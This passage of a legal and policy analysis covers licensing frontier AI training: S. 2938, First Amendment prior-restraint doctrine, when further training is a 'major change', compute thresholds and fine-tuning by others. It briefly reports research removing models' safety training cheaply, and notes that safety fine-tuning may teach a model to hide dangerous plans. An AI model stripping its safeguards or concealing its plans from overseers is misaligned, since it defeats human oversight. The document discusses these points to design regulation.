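The other bill is less like a licence than it looks. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require developers of advanced AI to take part. They would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Nobody could deploy an advanced system without complying, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

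The bill makes deployment conditional only on the developer's participation. The department would test the system and give the developer a formal report on its risks, but a developer that cooperated fully could then release the model even if the report was alarming. The bill therefore does not require authorization even at deployment, because officials have no power to refuse it.

S. 2938 affects training more than its ban suggests. The ban covers only access outside the developer's custody, so it does not restrict internal use. But the bill's definition of a developer includes someone who takes steps to start a training run, so the duty to supply information could begin that early. The bill would also require the department to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, including recommendations on licensing. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the last recorded action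 was the bill's referral to committee on the day Hawley introduced it.

These rules and bills are useful comparisons for a government designing a licence, but they are not evidence that States regard requiring one as an international duty. Executive Order 14409 expressly disclaims such a duty.

### Is a training licence a prior restraint?

An American licensing law would face a constitutional challenge as a prior restraint, which is an official order or permit requirement that blocks speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Since *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court has treated prior restraints as the most suspect kind of limit on speech under the First Amendment. The commentary *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* already applies the term "prior restraint" to the White House framework.

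The closest precedent concerns encryption. In the 1990s the US government told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, that he needed an export licence to publish the source code of an encryption program. A federal appeals court held in 1999 that the requirement was a prior restraint, because programmers use source code to express ideas to each other and officials had almost unlimited discretion over licences. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final ruling. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but said the government has more room to regulate it because code also has a practical function.

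A developer could argue that publishing model weights is like publishing code. It could add that a State which controls training controls the means of making speech, and cite *Minneapolis Star* (1983), in which the US Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink.

A training licence can regulate a dangerous activity without regulating ideas. The government may control how a laboratory handles a deadly virus, even though it could rarely stop the scientists from publishing a paper about it. Under *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a law that limits expression only as a side effect can stand if it serves a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restricts no more expression than it needs to. Conditions on containment, weight security and hacking tests fit that description fairly well, but a condition on the political opinions a model may express would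 not.

The comparison with the laboratory is imperfect. A virus can infect someone whatever the scientists write, while much of a model's danger comes from the text it produces, such as instructions for making a pathogen. A licence based on that danger would look more like regulation of content. Courts have not settled how much protection a model's output or weights receive, so it is uncertain whether a training licence would survive a court challenge.

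Legislators could make an authorization requirement more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly and bear the burden of proof, with prompt review by a court. An AI statute could adopt those safeguards and list narrow technical grounds for refusal. It could also exempt research papers and regulate open release of weights in a separate part, so that a court could strike down one part and keep the rest. A long wait for foreign governments' replies would be harder to defend, which is another reason to consult them about a yearly programme.

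This makes prior authorization under Article 6 somewhat easier to defend than a licence at release. Before training, there is no finished work for an official to suppress, and the main conditions concern chips, networks and tests.

The White House framework is in a weaker position. The Supreme Court held in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) that informal official pressure can amount to censorship, so calling a review voluntary does not make it constitutional. Tillipman notes that the order gives developers no enforceable right or remedy, and the Center for American Progress fears that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's outputs as a condition of release. The framework therefore carries much of the constitutional risk of licensing but does not meet Article 6's requirement of prior authorization.

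### When the constitution and the duty conflict

If a treaty or customary law bound the United States to a duty of prior authorization, an American court's decision to strike down a training licence would not excuse a breach of that duty. Under Article 3 of the Commission's separate articles on State responsibility (reprinted in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Compilation of Relevant Documents from the Work of the International Law Commission*, 2006), international law alone determines whether a State has committed a wrongful act. The *Alabama* tribunal had likewise held that inadequate statutes did not excuse Britain.

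The United States has faced such a conflict before. In July 2008, the International Court of Justice ordered the country not to execute José Medellín, a Mexican national in Texas, while a dispute about his right to consular help was pending. The US Supreme Court had held that neither an earlier judgment of the international court nor a presidential memorandum bound the Texas courts. Texas executed him in August, and in January 2009 the international court found that the United States had breached its order.

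Article 6 lets the State choose the form of authorization, which gives a government room to avoid the conflict. If the First Amendment ruled out one kind of licence, Congress could try another that regulated the physical conduct of the run, such as a permit to operate a large cluster for a described training project. It would have to look for such a form before concluding that the Constitution prevented it from requiring authorization.

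| Rule | When it applies | Power to refuse | Passes Article 6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it, possibly before training | None over training; later powers over the market | No |
| California's SB 53 | Mainly at release, with regular summaries on internal use | None | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Registration of the developer, from January 2027 | None over a training run | No |
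| Executive Order 14409 and the White House framework | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | None on paper; in practice, officials held back a broad launch | No |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | A pause on advanced development, then approval before deployment | Yes, at deployment | Only if the agency also requires approval before training |
| S. 2938 (bill) | Information duties from the start of training; ban on deployment without participation | None; officials test and report | No |

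## Is scaling up or further training a "major change"?

Further training of a licensed model is a "major change" under Article 6(1)(b) if it may increase the risk of harm abroad or alter the nature or scope of that risk. A fairly small amount of training can do this, and so can a change that involves no training. Licence holders need a rule for which changes require new permission, and a rule based only on added FLOP would misclassify several ordinary cases.

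### What the Commission's examples would mean for AI

The International Law Commission's examples of major changes include building more production capacity, using new technology on a large scale in an existing activity, re-routing a motorway, and altering a runway so that aircraft take off and land in a different direction. Changes in the volume or type of production, in physical structure or in emissions could also count, as could a change that takes the activity above an allowed threshold.

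A longer training run on more chips is the obvious AI equivalent of extra production capacity, but running more copies of a model also adds capacity. A factory's capacity is the amount it can produce, and an AI company produces its models' work. A developer permitted to run a hundred copies of a hacking agent in a test environment therefore adds capacity if it runs a hundred thousand, even though the weights stay the same.

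A developer would be using new technology on a large scale if it took a model trained only to predict text and used reinforcement learning to train it to operate computers. Because the use must be "large-scale", research such as trying a new algorithm on a small model would not count, though using that algorithm for the full training run might.

The FLOP budget in the licence could count as an allowed threshold, but FLOP do no damage themselves. The danger limits described earlier are a closer match to a factory's emissions limit, which applies to the thing that does the damage.

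The runway is the most useful example for AI. The airport may have the same aircraft and make the same noise as before, but its flight path now passes over different people. Similarly, when a developer gives an unchanged model live internet access, the model can reach other people's systems. This alters the scope of the risk without adding any FLOP.

The Commission asks only whether a change "may" increase or alter the risk, so the regulator does not have to prove that it will. The word "major" must still exclude some changes, or every bug fix would need a permit, but the Commission gives no percentage as a threshold. It is sensible to read "major" as referring to the possible effect on the risk rather than the amount of engineering. A change that makes a disaster more likely would therefore be major even if it took little engineering, while a much larger project to improve a model's translation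 of poetry might not be.

The Commission also has planned changes in mind. Paragraph 1(b) does not clearly apply to an unplanned change, such as a model turning out to be much better at hacking than its developer forecast. The original licence has to deal with such changes through hold points and danger limits.

### A larger successor needs permission either way

Suppose the developer of a licensed 10²⁶ FLOP model wants to train a successor three times as large. If the licence covers a single training run, the successor is a new activity and needs permission under paragraph 1(a). If the licence covers the developer's whole programme, the successor is a major change to that programme under paragraph 1(b). Under the project licence recommended earlier, a successor trained from scratch would be a new project, while one trained from the old weights would be a change to the existing project.

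The label makes little difference to the State's other duties. Article 7 requires a risk assessment for "any decision in respect of the authorization" of a covered activity, which is wide enough to include a decision on a major change. The duty to notify other States depends on what the assessment finds. A developer might still call the successor an upgrade and argue that the upgrade is not "major". That argument would fail for a tripling of compute. It is more plausible for smaller changes to a licensed model, which are much harder to classify.

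### How much improvement comes after pre-training

Until about 2023, developers improved their models mainly through more pre-training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the increase in pre-training between OpenAI's GPT-1 and GPT-4 at a factor of a million. Developers have since made little progress in scaling up pre-training, and have instead applied large amounts of reinforcement learning to existing pre-trained models. The industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, similarly attribute the major gains of the preceding months to more computation for reinforcement learning.

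Early on, this extra training used little computation compared with pre-training. The Chinese developer DeepSeek made its R1-Zero model by applying reinforcement learning to a model it had already pre-trained. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, this took 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75% of the computation used for pre-training. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that the model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. When the trained model answered each question 64 times and the company took the most common answer, the score reached 86.7% without any further training.

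A model's mathematics score is little evidence of how dangerous it is. But reinforcement learning improves whatever a grader can check, and a program can check whether a computer break-in succeeded about as easily as it can check a sum.

Developers now spend more on reinforcement learning. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, gives a cost of $2.6 million for reinforcement learning on the larger model. Each training step used about 25,000 attempts at tasks, with more than 100,000 tokens in a typical attempt. According to a marketing blog, Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), the coding-tool company Cursor increased reinforcement learning twentyfold on the same base model for Composer 1.5, and used more computation for it than for pre-training.

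Money can be converted roughly into FLOP. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that reinforcement learning uses 5% to 20% of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15% to 35% for pre-training, because the model spends much of the time generating its attempts. Take a chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second that rents for $2 an hour:

- MiMo's $2.6 million buys 1.3 million chip-hours, or about 2 to 9 × 10²³ FLOP.
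- R1-Zero's 100,000 chip-hours come to about 2 to 7 × 10²² FLOP.

Reinforcement learning on MiMo's scale would therefore add less than 1% to the training compute of a 10²⁶ FLOP model. Fine-tuning also typically uses less than 1% of pre-training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

Better algorithms can add capability without adding FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, so a developer that repeats a 10²⁶ FLOP run with methods a year newer gets roughly what 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have achieved with the old ones. This is consistent with Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Finding better algorithms also takes computation, but mostly in separate experiments. Epoch AI found that final training runs account for only a minority of developers' research computing, so a count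 of one model's FLOP leaves out most of the computation that contributed to its capability.

The count also omits the computation a model uses when it answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing threshold regimes and finds that all of them count training compute but none attaches a duty to computation at use. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a reported ratio of about one to four between computation for training and for use, and expects the share for use to grow. It adds that training a model to benefit from longer thinking can take very little computation and still improve performance a great deal.

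Total compute is still informative. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compared models before and after post-training. Pre-trained models with more compute often scored lower than others with less, but the best scores developers reached after post-training rose much more consistently with compute. A regulator can therefore use a model's total FLOP to judge how capable further training might make it, but not when that particular model will reach that level.

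Added FLOP can also overstate a change. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* found that different training methods plateau at different levels of performance, so a developer with a poor method could use a lot of compute and gain little.

### Counting computation

The simplest way to decide whether a change is major is to add up all the compute used to train the model so far. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts compute this way in its definition of a frontier model. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, so a company cannot stay under 10²⁶ FLOP by calling the last part of its training an update.

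SB 53 uses this total to determine which models it covers, but does not specify how much extra compute makes a change important. A developer must publish a new report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, but each large developer explains in its own safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

A licensing law could add fixed steps. Suppose a developer needed fresh permission whenever a model's total had grown by a quarter since the last approval. For a 10²⁶ FLOP model, the next step would be at 1.25 × 10²⁶. Developers could apply this rule easily, because they already track their computing. But a company could repeat a reinforcement learning run of MiMo's size more than 25 times before it reached the step. (The EU's one-third rule for people who modify someone else's model also relies on a proportion of compute.)

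Legislators would have to say which computation counts. In MiMo's reinforcement learning, the training itself accounted for 43.5% of the cost, the model's attempts at tasks for 43.8%, and grading those attempts for 12.7%. A law that counted only the computation used to adjust weights would leave out the work behind more than half of that cost. SB 53 refers to "computing for" reinforcement learning, which seems broad enough to include all three.

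Distillation, in which a developer trains a new and usually smaller model on the outputs of an old one, could also reset the total to zero. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that this can produce comparable abilities with much less compute. The new model is arguably not a modification of the old one, so under SB 53's wording the old total may not count toward the new model's.

A separate limit on post-training would be stricter. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the race to superhuman AI, has drafted a treaty with such a limit. Its *Article IV* would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training run above 10²³ FLOP. States would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to an international agency before starting them. A run would count as approved if the agency did not respond or ask for more time within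 30 days. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, and MIRI's is the only one with a numerical threshold for post-training.

Even a limit of 10²³ FLOP leaves ample room for a method that needs little compute. On the estimate above, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used less than that. MIRI's draft would have stopped that model anyway, because its pre-training used more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

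A licensed 10²⁶ FLOP model is a hundred times over the training limit in MIRI's draft, so the draft has no rule for changing one. A licensing State could apply the draft's ratio and set the post-training limit at a tenth of the training limit, which would be 10²⁵ FLOP for this model. A run like MiMo's would use at most a tenth of that.

### Letting the developer screen its own changes

Under American nuclear law, whether a change to a reactor needs approval depends on the change's effect rather than its size. *Changes, tests, and experiments*, section 50.59 of the federal nuclear regulations in the eCFR, lets the operator alter the plant or its procedures without a licence amendment unless the change affects the technical specifications in the licence or meets one of eight criteria. The operator screens changes itself, but it must keep a written evaluation of why each change did not need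 an amendment and send the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a summary at least every 24 months.

Most of the criteria translate fairly naturally to AI:

| What the nuclear operator checks | A possible AI version |
|---|---|
| More than a minimal increase in how often a known accident happens, or in its consequences | A higher score on a dangerous skill, or more damage if the model escaped |
| More than a minimal increase in how often safety equipment malfunctions, or in the consequences | Monitoring or refusals that fail more often, or with worse results |
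| An accident of a new type, or a malfunction with a new result | A danger that the risk assessment did not consider, such as the model copying itself to other machines |
| A limit exceeded or altered for a barrier that holds in radioactive material | Wider network access or weaker security for the weights |
| A different method of evaluation from the one behind the safety analysis | New tests in place of those the regulator relied on |

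The last row would stop a developer from making a model look safer by changing the test. Section 50.59 also covers tests and experiments that use equipment outside the bounds in the plant's safety report. A developer would be doing much the same if it tested its model with one hour of computation per task and then let it work for a week.

Applying this rule to AI would require a broad definition of change. An early version of SB 1047, described in a California Assembly analysis, defined post-training modification broadly, as changing a model's capabilities by any means, including giving it tools or data, removing safeguards or combining it with other software.

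The phrase "more than a minimal increase" is the weak point. A nuclear operator can compare a change with an accident analysis refined over decades, but nobody has a comparable estimate of how often a frontier model will escape or help someone make a pathogen. An AI regulator would therefore have to rely mainly on test scores, fixed limits and the question about new types of danger. If test results did not show whether an increase was minimal, the developer should have to ask for authorization.

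American regulators are giving nuclear operators more freedom to make changes. In June 2026 the NRC (2026) accepted a risk-informed alternative to the usual criteria for evaluating changes at certain plants. In July it proposed letting operators use numerical risk results to show that an increase in risk is minimal, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The proposal would also let operators with an approved checking programme change some methods of analysis without asking first. It was apparently still pending in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major revision of reactor regulations under the same executive order. These reforms depend on risk calculations that AI developers do not have, so they are a poor reason to loosen an AI rule.

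Self-screening is compatible with Article 6 if the State sets the criteria and checks how developers apply them. The State would still have to require permission for every major change, and careless supervision would itself be a failure of due diligence. A report every two years would come far too late, because at the rate METR measured, the length of task that AI agents can handle would grow about fiftyfold between reports. Developers should send their evaluation before making a change, so that the regulator can object if the evaluation is doubtful.

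### Approving a range of changes in advance

Medical device makers can get permission for future changes when they apply to sell a device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how this works for devices that contain AI. The maker describes the changes it plans, the methods it will use to make and test them, and their likely effect on benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan with the device, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again.

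FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the previous version, tightly limits this freedom. It recommends only a few specific changes, each of which the maker can test. The maker must set the passing score beforehand. If a change fails the test, or the maker uses a different method, the plan no longer covers that change and the maker will probably need a new approval. Changing the plan itself usually requires approval too. A maker that departs from its plan may be selling an illegal device, which the FDA can seize.

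For a frontier model, a plan might allow safety fine-tuning up to 10²³ FLOP, corrections to factual errors and support for new languages. After each change, the developer would run a fixed set of tests. The plan would no longer cover any version that scored more than a few points higher on hacking or biology than the version the State approved, or that refused fewer dangerous requests. MIRI's draft contains a more limited form of this idea, in which the international agency approves a set of minor adjustments before a run begins and the developer reports each one it makes.

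An advance plan fits Article 6 better than self-screening does, because a public authority assesses and permits the changes before they happen. But it works best for a product with a narrow purpose, such as software that examines skin lesions, because the maker can say what a good result looks like. A frontier model has no single purpose, and its plan should never cover a change meant to find out what new abilities the model can gain.

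### Five changes to one model

Suppose a State has licensed a project to train, test and use a 10²⁶ FLOP model. The developer now considers five changes:

1. It fine-tunes the model with 10²² FLOP to refuse more dangerous requests. On the 100,000 chips from the earlier example, this takes about four minutes.
2. It uses 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for reinforcement learning on software tasks, and expects the model to become much better at hacking. This takes about two weeks at the same speed, and longer if reinforcement learning uses the chips less efficiently.
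3. It trains a successor from scratch with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.
4. It retrains the model from scratch with the original 10²⁶ FLOP, but with an algorithm that gets three times as much out of each one.
5. It does no training, but lets the model use a hundred times as much computation on each task as it did in the licensed tests.

The table shows whether each change would need new authorization. The cumulative rule uses the 25% step suggested above. The MIRI column uses the draft treaty's limits, under which the original model would already be illegal.

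| Change | Article 6 | Cumulative compute | MIRI's draft treaty | Nuclear-style screening | Advance change plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety fine-tuning, 10²² FLOP | No, if tests confirm that the risk has not risen | No; the total grows by 0.01% | Report first; a tenth of the post-training limit | No, but the developer records its reasons | No, if the plan lists it and the model passes |
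| 2. Reinforcement learning, 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes | Yes; the total grows by 50% | Banned; 500 times the post-training limit | Yes; more than a minimal increase | Yes; outside any sensible plan |
| 3. Successor, 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes, as a new activity or a major change | Yes; three times the licensed total | Banned; 300 times the training limit | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Better algorithm, 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes, as a new activity or a major change | No; the new model's total is the same | Banned, but only because of its size | Yes; new method and higher expected ability | Yes, unless the State has already assessed the algorithm |
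| 5. A hundred times more computation at use | Yes, if this may raise a dangerous skill beyond what the State assessed | No | Not counted as training | Yes; outside the tested bounds | Yes, above the amount the plan tested |

Changes 3 and 4 should produce models of about the same ability, so they pose about the same risk. But the cumulative rule requires permission for only one of them.

The rule gives the right answer for change 2, but partly by luck. If a better method produced the same jump in hacking ability with 10²⁴ FLOP, the total would grow by only 1% and the developer would not have to seek authorization. If the developer spent the full 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on something harmless, it would need authorization for a change that might not be major under Article 6. That mistake would waste some time and money, whereas the first could let a covered change go ahead without authorization.

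The classification of change 5 is less certain than the table suggests. More computation helps a lot with some tasks and hardly at all with others, and the developer may not know which until it tries, so it could first run a trial inside the licensed containment. If a hundred times the computation makes no difference to the model's dangerous skills, the change is not major. If the developer has no results, the word "may" in the Commission's test is a reason to ask for permission.

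A sensible licence would combine three of these methods. An approved plan would cover routine changes such as change 1. The developer would screen all other changes against the regulator's criteria and submit its evaluation beforehand. A compute step would apply automatically as a backstop, because a large addition of FLOP is easy to verify. It would catch change 2 even if the developer failed to forecast the rise in hacking ability.

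### Would constant updating make prior approval unworkable?

Developers will object that they change their models too often for officials to approve each change. Reinforcement learning alters the weights at every step, and a company may update a model whenever users find a fault. If developers also had to wait six months for other States to reply before each major change, a model could become obsolete before they could legally make the first upgrade.

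Article 6 does not require a permit for each update. The original licence covers the steps of the planned run, and a change plan can cover most later fixes. Reactor operators and device makers also make changes regularly, and their regulators see only a small share of them in advance. An AI developer would have to apply only for the few changes that could make a model considerably more dangerous, and it ought to be testing those carefully anyway.

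Waiting is also less of a burden than it is for a first licence, because the developer can keep using and selling the approved version while the regulator considers the new one. The developer still loses time against competitors.

A major change may require its own notice to other States, so the six-month wait needs a separate solution. The yearly programme notice described earlier could include the change plan and the larger upgrades the developer expects to make. Foreign governments would then have commented on change 2 before the developer applied to make it. An unforeseen upgrade would still need a new notice.

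Urgent safety fixes should not have to wait for approval. A licence can let the developer cut off a tool, block a type of request or withdraw a model immediately, and tell the regulator afterwards. Fine-tuning needs more caution, even when its purpose is safety. Training a model to stop writing down dangerous plans may only teach it to hide them, so the fix should go through the usual tests before it becomes permanent.

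The objection is much stronger for a model that keeps learning while people use it. Each version may last only minutes, so the developer cannot finish testing one before the next replaces it. A State could permit this within limits, for example by requiring the developer to test saved copies every day and return to the last approved copy if a dangerous skill improves. But if the developer cannot say what the model might learn between tests, it has no basis for claiming that the changes will be minor. In that case, the State should refuse to permit continuous learning until the developer can say.

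## Can fine-tuning bring an exempt model under Article 6?

Fine-tuning can bring an exempt model under Article 6 if it may make the model dangerous to people abroad. Article 6(1)(c) requires permission for any plan to change a harmless activity in a way that may turn it into a covered one. Somebody could therefore need permission to train a model further, for example on working attack code, even if its developer needed none to train it originally.

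Paragraph 1(c) applies when the original model was harmless. The International Law Commission calls the original activity "otherwise innocuous", which refers to its actual risk rather than to a national compute threshold. If a model was dangerous from the start, training it already required authorization under paragraph 1(a), even below 10²⁵ FLOP.

Under paragraph 1(c), the regulator lacks the risk assessment and the contact it would already have if a licence holder were planning a major change. It may never have heard of the model, and the person changing it may have no connection with the company that trained it. The project can be a covered activity even if that person suspects no danger, because the test is what a properly informed observer would know.

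Article 6 binds the State, so a hobbyist's duty to apply for authorization has to come from national law. The State must write a rule that people can follow before they start training, and how hard that is depends on who is fine-tuning the model.

### Who would have to apply?

The easiest case is a developer that extends its own model. Suppose it trained the model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under a national threshold of 10²⁵, and the model had no dangerous skills. The developer plans another 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning on hacking tasks, which would cost about $2.8 million at the prices used earlier. The developer is the operator, and it knows its total compute and what the training is for. The State of origin is the State where the training takes place. If the developer rents chips abroad, its home State may have jurisdiction too. The International Law Commission expects States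 with concurrent jurisdiction to comply individually and, when appropriate, jointly, but gives priority to the territorial State when their claims compete.

A rule that adds up all the compute would cover the hacking project, since the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer that expects to stay below 10²⁵ should keep tracking its compute throughout the model's life, and notify the Commission if the total will exceed that threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, propose a looser rule for the United States, which would count fine-tuning only if it used more than 15% of the original compute. They chose that figure because they found a statistically significant performance gain of about 2% when fine-tuning used 14.4%. The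 hacking project would count because it used 22%. A project that used 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 13%, would not count, even though it would also take the total past the threshold. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero used only 3.75%, so it would not count either.

In the second case, a company fine-tunes a licensed model through the developer's service. For instance, a drug company might upload examples from its own research. The developer trains the model on its own computers, and the drug company gets a customized version without holding the weights. This fine-tuning is a change to the developer's licensed activity. It could also bring the drug company under paragraph 1(c), since the company's earlier use of the model was harmless.

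When a developer fine-tunes a model for a drug company, either company might be the operator. The European Commission decides case by case who has modified the model, and says that control over the weights may be an important factor. That would point to the developer, which also makes sense for Article 6 because the developer can test the new version and switch it off. The State of origin would normally be the State where the developer runs the training, though the drug company's home State may share jurisdiction. Neither company can judge the risk well alone, because the drug company knows what it wants the model to do and the developer knows what the model can already do. Since the developer holds a licence, the regulator can require it to collect the missing information, and the drug company need not apply separately.

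With open weights, there may be no such company to rely on. For example, a student in Portugal might download a Chinese model and fine-tune it on rented chips in Iceland. The student would be the operator, and Iceland would be the State of origin because the training happens there. Portugal may also have jurisdiction. China was the State of origin for the first training run, but that does not make it responsible for authorizing the student's project. Only the student has to know that the project needs permission, and the student may well be unaware of this.

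The student may also lack the information to judge the danger. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) warns that people who modify someone else's model may know too little about it to identify the risks they create. The original developer is also unlikely to predict every modification.

### The European Union's one-third rule

Under the EU's AI Act, fine-tuning can produce a new model, but the Act doesn't specify when the person who did it becomes a "provider", the EU's term for whoever develops a model and puts it on the market. The European Commission said in July 2025 that someone who modifies another developer's model becomes a provider only if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its "indicative criterion" is that the modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

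The threshold for a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP is therefore about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the modifier cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the threshold is instead a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model. The costs below assume the same chip as before, at $2 an hour.

| Original model | One-third line | Approximate cost of reaching it |
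|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $46 million |
| 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the example from the start | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $28 million |
| Compute unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $4.6 million |
| Compute unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² FLOP | $46,000 |

Oddly, a developer's secrecy about training compute can make the rule stricter for others who modify its model. Someone who modifies a 10²⁶ FLOP model but cannot estimate its training compute reaches the threshold after using a tenth as much compute as someone who can.

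The EU's draft guidelines were much stricter than the final version. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines* describes a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP for outside modifiers. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, the original developer would also have created a distinct model by crossing it. For a 10²⁶ FLOP model, the final version raised the threshold for outside modifiers about 10,000-fold. It also treats anything the original developer does later as part of the same model, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have used a fixed threshold, which Pistillo and Villalobos give as 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of fine-tuning at a cost of more than $10 million. That is close to the EU's final figure for a 10²⁶ FLOP model.

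The European Commission defends a relative line by arguing that larger models take more compute to modify, so a proportion treats all models equally. This is only partly right, because training a model on more data also raises the line for anyone who modifies it, even though the extra data doesn't increase the compute a given modification takes. By the earlier rule of thumb, training takes 6 × weights × tokens, and fine-tuning all the weights takes 6 × weights × new tokens. The number of weights cancels out, so the line comes to a third of the original tokens. For the example model, trained on 20 trillion tokens, that is almost 7 trillion new tokens.

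The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers will become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and treats the one-third figure as the test itself. The underlying test in the guidelines, however, is a significant change, including a change in systemic risk, so a small but dangerous modification could arguably meet it. That reading would bring the EU closer to paragraph 1(c). Neither text is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

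The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), an overview last updated in October 2026. But the one-third rule is in the guidelines, not the Act, so the European Commission can change it without new legislation. The rule also has more force now that the EU's AI Office can enforce the duties on model providers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office gained this power on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

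### How little training can change the risk

Weakening a model's safeguards takes far less than a third of the original compute. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarizes several experiments. Qi and colleagues weakened safety training with a few adversarial examples, and found that fine-tuning on harmless data could also weaken it. Yang and colleagues weakened it with about a hundred examples. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 in computing. Zhan and colleagues removed protections from a closed model through its developer's own fine-tuning service.

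At $2 per chip-hour, $200 buys about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Meta used about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP to train the 70-billion-parameter base model on 2 trillion tokens, so Lermen and colleagues needed roughly 0.02% of the original compute. The one-third threshold would have been about 2,000 times higher than the amount they used.

These experiments involved older models, and Llama 2 was probably too weak to help much with a disaster whether it refused or not. Removing refusals adds no knowledge, so it makes a model dangerous only if the model already has the dangerous skill. If it does and its weights are public, anyone with $200 may be able to use that skill. Such a model was never harmless, and the State should have required authorization before its developer trained and published it. Requiring authorization for later fine-tuning under paragraph 1(c) would come too late to correct that mistake.

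Adding a skill is different because it can turn a harmless model into a dangerous one, and the evidence on it is less direct. Pistillo and Villalobos compared three families of fine-tuned models with their originals. The fine-tuning always took less than 10% of the compute used to train the original model. They conclude that fine-tuning can have a significant effect on narrow tasks but usually does little for general ability. The small effect on general ability is only mildly reassuring, since finding security flaws is a fairly narrow task. But the comparison didn't measure dangerous skills, so it can't show how much training they would take.

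Most commercial developers offer fine-tuning, so the weakness isn't limited to open-weight models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) therefore objects that restricting open weights misses the real weakness. But a developer that runs the service can reject training data, test the result and withdraw a bad version, whereas nobody can withdraw weights that thousands of people have copied. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds safeguards much easier to remove from open-weight models, though it adds that many users will lack the skill or incentive to do so and that the concern is with highly motivated attackers.

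### What should trigger the duty to apply?

A compute test works acceptably for developers that extend their own models, because they make large changes and already track the compute they use. It would miss most of the dangerous cases when anyone else modifies a model.

Under a capability test, the State would require permission if fine-tuning might push a model past a set level of skill in hacking or biology. The test addresses the dangerous skills directly, but whoever fine-tunes the model, like the developer of a new one, can't measure those skills in advance. A company could forecast them from a small trial in containment, which a student couldn't run, and few people outside large laboratories and government institutes can safely test whether a model helps with pathogens.

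A test of purpose is cheaper, and people can apply it before they start fine-tuning. The State would publish a list of aims that need permission, such as training a model to break into computers, design dangerous viruses or ignore its safety training. This fits the International Law Commission's view that, with few exceptions, an activity's risk depends mainly on the particular application, its context and how people carry it out. However, people can lie about their purpose. Even an honest answer may miss the risk, because Qi and colleagues found that harmless data can weaken safeguards by accident. People who build hacking tools to defend networks would also have to apply, but a regulator should usually approve them quickly.

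The third option is to require whoever publishes the weights to first test what an attacker could do with them. The developer would use perhaps 1% of the training compute to fine-tune copies of the model for dangerous skills and remove their refusals. For a 10²⁶ FLOP model, this would cost about $1.4 million. If any copy crossed a danger limit, the State would refuse to let the developer publish. The regulator would have to supervise only a few companies, and they know their models best.

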